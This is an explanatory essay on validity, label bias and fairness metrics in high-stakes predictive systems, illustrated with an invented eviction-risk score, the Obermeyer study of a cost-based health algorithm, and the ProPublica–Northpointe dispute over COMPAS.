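# Does it work, and is it fair? Validity and value misalignment in high-stakes predictive systems

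## The two questions and how each is measured

A predictive system estimates how likely a person is to do something or have something happen to them, and an official or company acts on the estimate. Courts use such systems when deciding whom to hold before trial, child welfare offices when choosing which families to investigate, employers when sorting applicants, and hospitals when offering extra care. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 applications, found by searching 387 reports, articles and web pages, in which machine learning predicts a future event in a person's life and the prediction is used to make a decision about that person. Developers tend to claim that these products are highly accurate, treat demographic groups fairly, and reduce the work of human decision-makers.

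Accuracy and fairness are separate claims that need separate evidence. Validity is whether a system predicts what its makers say it predicts, in the setting where people use it. Value alignment is whether its goals and behaviour agree with the values of the people it affects. Fairness between groups is the best known of these values, which also include privacy, transparency and accountability.

### An invented score

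Suppose a city has enough money to help only some of the tenants who are behind on rent. It buys a score that estimates each household's chance of losing its home within a year. Households at 40% or above get a caseworker and a grant.

The city wants to know who will lose a home against their will, in whatever way it happens. Nobody records that, so the vendor trained and tested the score on eviction orders, which courts do record. Involuntary loss of a home is what researchers call the construct, the thing one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The eviction order is the proxy outcome, or label, which is the recorded outcome that stands in for the construct.

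To check the validity of this score, one would ask whether households above 40% lose their homes far more often than households below it. To check its alignment, one would ask whether the grants reach different groups of tenants fairly, whether tenants agreed to the use of their payment records, and whether a family without a grant can find out why. A score can pass one check and fail the other. An excellent forecast remains accurate when landlords use it to decide whom to turn away, while a score no better than a lottery can still spread grants evenly across districts and give no group a reason to envy another.

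| | Aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | The score picks out households that do lose their homes, and those households get grants under rules that tenants helped to write. | The score is just as accurate, but the city sells it to landlords, who refuse leases to anyone above 40%. |
| **Not valid** | Tenants support the programme and every group gets its share, but flagged households lose their homes no more often than the rest. | The score mostly tracks how often a tenant has complained about repairs, and landlords buy it. |

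Real systems seldom sit squarely in one cell, since both properties come in degrees.

### Validity, value alignment and reliability

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) provides the definitions that fit these cases best. It defines a measure, test or model as valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer means to measure. A predictive model must also be acceptably accurate, both on its developers' data and in real use. Value alignment requires the system's goals and behaviour to comply with the collective values of the relevant stakeholders, including the communities affected by the system and the frontline staff who work with it. Reliability is the extent to which the output stays consistent and repeatable across different users, occasions, conditions and instruments that measure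 the same thing.

A reliable score can still be invalid, because it can be wrong in the same way every time, but a very unreliable score cannot be valid. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that fast, so at least one of those scores did not measure it. Reliability also covers agreement between models. If a bank separately trains two models to predict loan default, and they often disagree about the same applicant, then whether that applicant gets a loan depends on which model the bank happened to choose.

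Coston and colleagues note that the three categories overlap, as in a British example that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch. The Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window that began on the date of the claim. A worker with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits in May. The measurement was unreliable because it depended on the day the window began, and invalid because it misstated monthly income. It also reduced benefits for people with irregular paydays, which most of them would consider unfair. Jacobs and Wallach count the social consequences of using a measurement as one aspect of its validity ("consequential validity"), which makes part of value alignment a matter of validity by definition. Coston and colleagues keep the terms separate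 and argue that validity is a precondition for values such as fairness.

### Kinds of validity

Most of the vocabulary for testing validity comes from psychology, where researchers have had to defend tests of things nobody can see, such as intelligence and depression. Construct validity concerns whether a score reflects the intended construct and not something else. No single test settles this, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence.

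Face validity means only that a measure looks plausible. Having it proves little, but lacking it counts heavily against a system. Software sold as a way to predict criminality from photographs of faces lacks face validity because a large body of research has discredited the idea that facial features reveal character.

A recorded outcome has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing beyond it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a fraud model at the UK Department for Work and Pensions. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department instead labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. That label includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

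A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low effectiveness score even though her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought highly of her, and this mismatch is evidence against the score. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two risk scores that both rest on arrest records will tend to agree whether or not either predicts crime.

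Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not mainly measure something other than the intended construct. Coston's example is a tool for diagnosing depression. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a tool that actually detects anxiety would still find many depressed patients and could look accurate in a trial while sending people to the wrong treatment. The natural check is whether the tool predicts depression better than anxiety.

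Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts a related event that its developers did not use in building it. If the invented housing score measures the risk of losing a home, households with high scores should turn up more often in the city's shelters a year later, even though shelter records played no part in the training. This test is stricter than the one machine learning developers usually run, which measures a model's accuracy on new data with the same label.

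The remaining two kinds come from the study of experiments. Internal validity is the degree to which a study's claims hold for the study itself. Suppose the vendor's data included a field that court clerks fill in only after an eviction. The model would then appear to predict evictions that had already happened, and its reported accuracy would be wrong even for the households in the test. Coston and colleagues also use the term for whether the inputs have a defensible causal connection to the outcome.

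External validity concerns whether a result holds for the people, places and times in which a system is actually used. In 2017 Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, and guessing yields 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals installed the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63.

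### Features, target and population

Developers looking for problems can use a simpler scheme. Coston and colleagues sort the common threats to validity by where they arise in the prediction problem: the features (which they call "attributes"), the target, or the population.

Features are the facts about a person that go into the model. They threaten validity when no plausible path connects them to the outcome. If eviction orders in the vendor's data happened to fall more often on tenants at even-numbered addresses, a model could learn the pattern and then predict poorly for next year's tenants. The path can be indirect. Race is an established risk factor for death from COVID-19, plausibly in part because of unequal access to health care, so using race to predict these deaths does not threaten validity in this way, but whether a model should use it is a question of values.

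Trouble with the target is trouble with the label. The commonest form is a proxy that departs from the construct, as when developers use arrests for crime or medical costs for illness. There are subtler forms too:

- A decision may serve several aims of which the label records one. The city may want to prevent evictions and also to keep children in the same school, and a score that serves the first aim may do badly on the two together. The technical name is omitted payoff bias.
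- The decision may change the outcome. Once the grants begin, many households at high risk will keep their homes because of the grant. If the vendor retrains the model on those records without allowing for this, such households will appear safe, and the new score will deny them the help that made them so.

A model's predictions can be invalid because the people in its data differ from the people it is used to make decisions about. Often this happens because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes were observed, a problem known as selective labels. A lender learns who repays only among applicants it approved, and a court learns who gets arrested again only among defendants it released. This mismatch distorts measures of fairness as well as accuracy. Coston and colleagues cite an analysis of New York's stop-and-frisk records in which a model's error rates showed no disparity among the people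 police had stopped, but significant disparities among all residents of the city. In consumer lending, disparities among approved applicants notably understated those among all applicants.

Moving a tool to a new place has a similar effect. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, used data on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some jurisdictions that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so detention thresholds based on the original data lead courts to detain too many people.

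No developer can remove every mismatch between the training data and the cases being predicted, because the data always come from the past and the predictions concern the future. The size of each mismatch and whom it affects are therefore what matter. Coston and colleagues propose a question-and-answer protocol for assessing both before anyone builds a model.

### Fairness metrics from one table

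A fairness metric is a statistic that an auditor computes for each group and compares across groups. Nearly all common metrics come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by predicted and recorded outcome.

Before paying out any grants, the city tests its new score on households that fell behind two years ago and looks up what happened to them. The records cover two groups of 1,000 households each. Most households in group A have written leases, while most in group B are recent immigrants who rent on a verbal agreement.

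| | Group A, eviction order | Group A, no order | Group B, eviction order | Group B, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (40% or above)** | 160 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 720 | 20 | 810 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group with a positive recorded outcome, is 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the score flags. It is 24% in group A (240 of 1,000) and 17% in group B (170 of 1,000).

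The *false positive rate* is the share of households the score flagged among those that received no eviction order. It is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 in group A and 90 of 900 in group B).

The *false negative rate* is the share of households the score missed among those that received an order. It is 20% in both groups (40 out of 200 and 20 out of 100).

The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged households that received no order. It is 80 out of 240 in group A, or 33%, and 90 out of 170 in group B, or 53%. Readers often confuse it with the false positive rate, which counts the same mistaken flags but divides them by all households that received no order.

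Measuring *calibration* requires the score, not just the flag. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Suppose 50 households in group A scored 30% and 15 of them received orders, while 20 households in group B scored 30% and 6 of them received orders. The score is calibrated at that value in both groups.

Which of these matters most depends on what follows from a flag. In the housing programme, a false negative means a family misses out on its grant, while a false positive costs the city some money. When a flag leads to jail or an investigation, a false positive harms the person flagged. The metrics can also conflict. This score has equal error rates in the two groups but unequal false discovery rates. Such conflicts are generally unavoidable when base rates differ, and they became the centre of the dispute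 over the criminal risk score COMPAS.

Overall accuracy, the share of households that the score classifies correctly, is 88% in group A and 89% in group B. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a score that flagged nobody would classify 900 of the 1,000 households in group B correctly. The textbook chapter *Classification* makes the same point with a model that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. Such a model is highly accurate but useless for assessing risk.

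### What a wrong label does to both checks

The same chapter writes the error rates as conditional probabilities. Let Ŷ be the prediction and Y the recorded outcome, each either 1 or 0. The false positive rate is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0), the probability of a flag given that the record is negative. The false negative rate is P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1). The false discovery rate is P(Y=0 | Ŷ=1), and calibration requires that P(Y=1 | score=s) equal s. The selection rate is P(Ŷ=1). Accuracy and all of these measures except the selection rate depend on Y. This is a weakness because Y here is an eviction order, which is not the same as the loss of a home.

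Now suppose that 100 further households in group B lost their homes without any court order, because the landlord changed the locks or told them to go. The score had flagged 20 of them and passed over the other 80. Group A, with its written leases, had no such cases. An error in the label that differs between groups in this way is called label bias. Moving the 100 households to where they belong changes the results for group B:

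| | Group A | Group B, by eviction order | Group B, by actual loss of home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 53% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89% | 83% |

The score misses half of the households in need in group B, but an auditor with the court records would report that it misses a fifth in each group. The records can also make the score look better calibrated for group B than it is. If 4 of the 14 group B households that scored 30% and received no order had lost their homes informally, the real rate at that score was 10 out of 20, or 50%. The false discovery rate, however, makes the score look worse for group B than it is.

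Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out this correction in general form for arrests and offences. Their "hidden recidivists" are people who reoffend without being caught. Let α be the share of a group who are hidden in this way, and α₀ the share who are hidden and whom the score did not flag. Let p₁₀ and p₁₁ be the shares with a positive record whom the score missed and caught. The true false negative rate is then

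(p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α).

For group B this is (0.02 + 0.08) / (0.02 + 0.08 + 0.10), or 50%. Nobody can calculate α₀ from the records alone. If the city learned that 100 households were missing, but not which ones, the true false negative rate could lie anywhere from 15% to 60%. Fogliato and colleagues simplify by assuming that there are no false arrests and that the records for one group are complete, as the housing example also does. They conclude that a model that appears fair as a predictor of re-arrest may be an unfair predictor of reoffending. This conclusion does not depend on one group's records being complete.

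There is no better record of offences to compare with, but medical imaging researchers sometimes have one for their scans and have scored the same predictions against both a good label and a poor one. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested software that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. They had radiologist-reviewed outlines for 76 scans and produced a second set using another model trained on expert outlines of other scans. They then scored the same predictions against both sets using the Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1.

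The software scored 0.897 against the expert outlines, and none of 63 statistical tests showed a significant difference by sex, race or age. It scored 0.973 against the machine-made outlines, and 11 of the 63 tests were significant, all of them for age, even though the age gap had shrunk from 2.7 points to 0.6. The software and the model that made the outlines had learned from overlapping data and resembled each other closely. Scores within each group therefore varied only about a quarter as much, so even a trivial gap was statistically significant. Juni and colleagues consider the gap clinically negligible on either measure. The sample is small and comes from one hospital system, which limits what can be concluded about the software, but it is enough to show that changing the label alone can reverse a fairness verdict.

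An auditor also can't simply correct for a known tendency, because flawed labels can make the measured gap between groups either too large or too small. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the measured disadvantage to younger patients was 40% larger against machine-made labels than against expert ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the reverse in tests with deliberately corrupted labels. On one set of images, as corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who worked to close the measured gap there could have widened the true one.

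The selection rate is calculated without labels, so biased labels cannot distort the measurement. In a simulation of lending with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that enforcing equal selection rates removed every disparity between groups, while enforcing any other fairness criterion failed because the others all depended on the biased label. The paper warns that this success was an artefact of the simple way the simulation distorted the labels and does not hold in general. The selection rate also ignores outcomes, so it does not measure whether the score flags the right people, and a lottery with equal odds for each group would satisfy the criterion.

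### Two ways to confuse the questions

A fairness result does not prove that a system works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that much writing on AI ethics assumes the products work, and they draw on 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed. They observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on whether selection rates for protected groups meet a four-fifths threshold, and rarely mention any check that the tool predicts who will do the job well. They also cite a paper, announced by Harrisburg University researchers in 2020, on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Even if the claim about bias had been true, the system could not have worked, because a person's face gives no basis for predicting criminality.

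Coston points out that more ordinary algorithms can also satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. Jacobs and Wallach worry that once somebody has labelled a system "fair", organisations may assume its fairness is guaranteed and adopt it without further scrutiny.

The opposite mistake is to treat accuracy as proof that the use of a system is right. As already described, accuracy against a label may not be accuracy about the construct. But even with a perfect label, accuracy would not be enough to justify a use. The housing score has the same confusion matrix whether the grants office or landlords use it, so the matrix cannot distinguish the two uses. Wang and colleagues add that good predictions may not lead to good decisions even when the purpose is sound, because the decision can change the outcome. If a court sets a higher bail because it expects a defendant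 to reoffend, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. A test of accuracy on past cases leaves out that effect because it measures how well the score forecasts, not what the court does with the forecast.

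## A health programme that predicted cost in place of illness

The invented housing score missed families who lost their homes without a court order. A commercial score that American hospitals use to allocate extra care made a similar mistake with real patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), could trace the cause because they had the score's inputs, outputs and training target, as well as the patients' medical records. Outside researchers seldom get this much access.

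### What the programme offered

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study was Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

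At the hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received a summary of their records and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

Ideally a hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Nobody records need directly either, so the developers trained the software to predict a patient's total medical spending over the coming year. Its inputs, taken from the previous year's insurance claims, included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Spending was therefore the label for the construct of health need, since Obermeyer and colleagues report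 that the algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs so that hospitals can manage them.

### Sicker at the same score

The sample covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All had either commercial insurance or Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people.

The main measure of illness was the number of active chronic conditions in a patient's records. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a doctor sees the patient, so laboratory results and blood pressure readings provided a useful second measure. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their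 systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier clinical research links a blood pressure gap of that size to a 7.6% difference in overall mortality, and an HbA1c gap of that size to a 30% difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated who would qualify if the gap disappeared. The simulation replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, but better software would not necessarily select the same patients, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows when the score is calculated, and never replaced a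 white patient with a sicker white one.

The researchers took their single-hospital result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

### Why the score looked calibrated

The Black patients in the hospital sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than the white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and planned operations, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

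Lack of insurance cannot explain this, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. They also point to the relationship between Black patients and their doctors, citing a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted notably more of the recommended preventive care.

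A simplified calculation shows how lower spending turns into a lower score. Suppose each additional condition adds *b* dollars to a patient's yearly spending, and a Black patient costs *d* dollars less per year than a white patient with the same number of conditions. Software that forecasts spending perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with *h* conditions and a Black patient with *h* + *d*/*b*. If *b* is $3,000 and *d* is $1,800, the Black patient needs 0.6 more conditions to get the same score. Forecasting costs more accurately does not help, because the costs themselves differ between equally sick patients.

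Checking the score against spending would have revealed little difference between Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

The score was therefore a valid forecast of cost but a poor measure of need. It had some use in finding ill people, since sicker patients cost more on average, but its errors mainly affected Black patients. They lost places in the programme because the software predicted the wrong quantity, so its poor validity caused a fairness problem.

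### Label bias in numbers

Using diagnosis as the label can also understate illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, using age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. Its scores understate the risk of actually having diabetes for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. One likely reason is that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health-related attributes.

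Two hypothetical districts, North and South, each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have diabetes. In North, which has a clinic on the high street, all 200 have a diagnosis. In South, where the nearest clinic is an hour away by bus, only 120 do.

A hospital trains a score on diagnoses and offers a place in its diabetes programme to everyone the score flags. In each district, the score flags 75% of people with a diagnosis and 10% of people without one. South's 80 undiagnosed diabetics have few medical records, so their data resemble those of healthy people, and the score flags 8 of them.

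| | North | South, by diagnosis | South, by actual illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 90 | 98 |
| Do not have diabetes | 800 | 880 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

As with the eviction orders, the error rates are equal when measured against the label but unequal when measured against the truth. The score misses 102 of the 200 diabetics in South (30 with a diagnosis and 72 without) and 50 in North.

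Equalising error rates would not make the programme fairer, because they are already equal. Suppose the hospital nevertheless lowers the threshold for South until it has as many places as North, 230 rather than 178. The 52 new places go to the people in South with the next highest scores. Say 8 are diagnosed diabetics who had narrowly missed the threshold. The other 44 come from the 792 people who have neither a diagnosis nor a flag. One in eleven of those 792 is diabetic, and the score does not distinguish them from the rest, so the hospital can expect 4 of these 44 to be diabetic and 40 to be healthy.

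The hospital could instead give everyone a blood test, retrain the score on the results, and use it to choose 230 people in each district. We assume that the new score works as well in South as the old one did in North, which is optimistic because the model also has less data about people who seldom see a doctor.

| South | Original score | Lower threshold | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 178 | 230 | 230 |
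| Diabetics reached | 98 | 110 | 150 |
| False negative rate | 51% | 45% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The lower threshold gives South its share of places, but most of the extra places go to people who do not need them. The threshold only sets how far down the list the hospital goes, so to move the undiagnosed diabetics up the list, the hospital has to change what the score predicts.

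### Retraining on a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the hospital's data. They trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

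| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen. It also raised the share of chronic conditions found among the chosen patients by about two fifths, so the new score was better at finding illness in general. The new model was partly evaluated on the target it was trained to predict, as the cost model was in the first column, but a hospital that wants to find ill patients has good reason to prefer that target.

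Another of their simulations fixed the number of patients enrolled at each level of the original score and varied only who they were. Patients picked at random within each level were 18.3% Black and accounted for 3.4% of all active chronic conditions. Those picked within each level for having the worst predicted health were 26.9% Black and accounted for 6.4% of the conditions. Both groups accounted for 4.4% of costs. People with the same cost score thus differed greatly in how ill they were likely to be, and no threshold on that score could have separated them.

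The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a new label on the national data, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. It reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%. They kept the same kind of inputs and the same training process, and needed no special technique for making models fair.

Adjusting a model without changing its target can narrow the gap between groups. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) trained models on spending in a national survey and found the same bias. Simple mitigation techniques then reduced the difference in health between the Black and white patients in the top tenth of predictions. Such methods are useful when no better label exists, but Coston and colleagues warn that trying to align a model with people's values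 can backfire if its target is wrong.

A developer who has only a poor label can also give the model less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reused the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, trained simple and complex models to predict future cost, and tested how well each identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some predictors could improve both accuracy and equity. This can happen because an input that mostly reflects how easily a person gets care will improve a forecast of spending but can make that forecast a worse guide to illness.

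In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors distinguish algorithms that have the right target but miss it for underserved groups from algorithms "aimed at the wrong target". The second problem, which they call "label choice bias", is far more common in their experience. A count of chronic conditions is a better label than total cost, but neither measures how much the programme would help a particular patient.

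### The case for predicting cost

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers use cost as a proxy for future need, while others want to find high-cost patients to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since these programmes exist partly to save money and the costliest patients might offer the largest savings.

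UnitedHealth defended the model by saying the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum called both the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. It said the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients, the most important being a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

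The data give little support to the point about doctors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% when the simulation picked patients at random at each level of the score, a difference that chance could easily explain. The enrolled patients also accounted for almost the same share of chronic conditions as the randomly picked ones, 3.3% compared with 3.4%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also influenced enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement, but it does show that the process as a whole corrected very little.

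The argument from savings is better, but it does not support using total cost as the target. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore focus mainly on avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs selected patients who accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and its group included half again as many Black patients. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2%, so predicting illness instead of total cost would have captured almost as much of the avoidable costs.

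Whether the score was valid depends on what its makers claimed. It was valid for identifying next year's most expensive patients, but not for identifying the sickest. A claim that it identified the patients on whom the programme would save the most money would need a different test, such as a trial that enrolled some high-scoring patients in the programme and not others. When nobody specifies the claim before testing, a company can sell a score as a measure of need and defend it as a measure of cost.

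The industry's tests could not have exposed the difference between predicting cost and predicting illness. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Courts have the same problem when they use re-arrests to judge a score meant to predict reoffending.

A score built for one purpose can also end up being used for another within the same company. One payer organisation, quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, described using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management and actuarial work. Expected spending is a natural target for an actuary setting premiums, but using it to decide who gets a nurse needs a separate justification.

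### What vendors and regulators did next

Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that also sells risk scores, acknowledged that most such scores predict cost rather than the burden of illness, and that the two do not always match. It warned that including past costs and procedures does not always improve a model's performance and may introduce bias. It also used Medicare data to check its own models for racial bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which researchers developed and piloted on models of hospital readmission, requires users to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

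New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Their letter identified reliance on past spending as the mechanism, but their demand was about discrimination. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reported a later memo from the state's insurance regulator. The memo requires insurers to assess outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate impact. It covers underwriting and pricing, so it does not address how patients are chosen for extra care.

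At federal level, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule in May 2024 that covers "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to machine learning. The text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, forbids hospitals, insurers and others under the rule from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other duties in May 2025. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concern gender identity in October 2025, but the remaining provisions are still in force (Federal Register, 2026).

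The duty to identify risky tools depends on their inputs, but the problem with Impact Pro was its target. The version in the study would fall under that duty because it used age and sex, though not race. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), guidance to hospitals from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, suggests asking vendors which inputs a tool uses and testing whether its output changes with the recorded race. Neither check would have revealed the bias against Black patients. The guidance also suggests auditing tools in use, which could reveal the bias if the hospital compares the scores with patients' health rather than their bills.

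## COMPAS and the dispute over predicted re-arrest

Hospitals can replace a bad label with a better one because they also hold diagnoses and blood tests. Courts have no comparable record of which defendants commit another crime, since many crimes are never discovered, so their tools rely on arrests. The best-known dispute about fairness in predictive systems concerned one of these tools, COMPAS, and for most of it both sides treated a new arrest as if it were a new crime.

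Northpointe, an American company now called equivant, created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998 to help plan the rehabilitation of offenders. Courts later adopted it for bail and sentencing. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, began the dispute in 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation which reported that scores like those from COMPAS were increasingly common in American courtrooms and informed decisions about release at every stage, from the setting of bond onwards. That year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores come with warnings about their limitations.

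The company bases its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. It told ProPublica that its formula for predicting future crime includes education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. It labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the score forecasts whether a person will commit another offence, minor or serious, in the two years after the assessment. When the company tested the score in 2009, however, it counted arrests that led to a charge rather than offences committed.

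### ProPublica's figures and the company's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, which the reporters obtained through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records, and found a wrong match in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. The reporters defined a recidivist as anyone with a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted both medium and high scores as a flag, because the developer's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores.

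After the reporters had dropped people with too short a follow-up, the counts for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black, new arrest | Black, no new arrest | White, new arrest | White, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (5 or above)** | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| **Not flagged** | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

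Northpointe published a critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a COMPAS flag predicted re-arrest about equally well for Black and white defendants. Among those flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), which is one minus the false discovery rate. A tool with equal PPVs across groups satisfies "predictive parity".

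The company also objected that ProPublica had ignored base rates and had set the cutoff too low. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered both points. When only high scores counted as a flag, the disparity grew, and Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. On base rates, a regression that adjusted for later recidivism, criminal history, age and gender still found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. The regression is a weaker answer to Northpointe than it sounds, because adjusting for later recidivism means comparing people with the same outcome, as the error rates already do, and the company had argued for comparing people with the same score.

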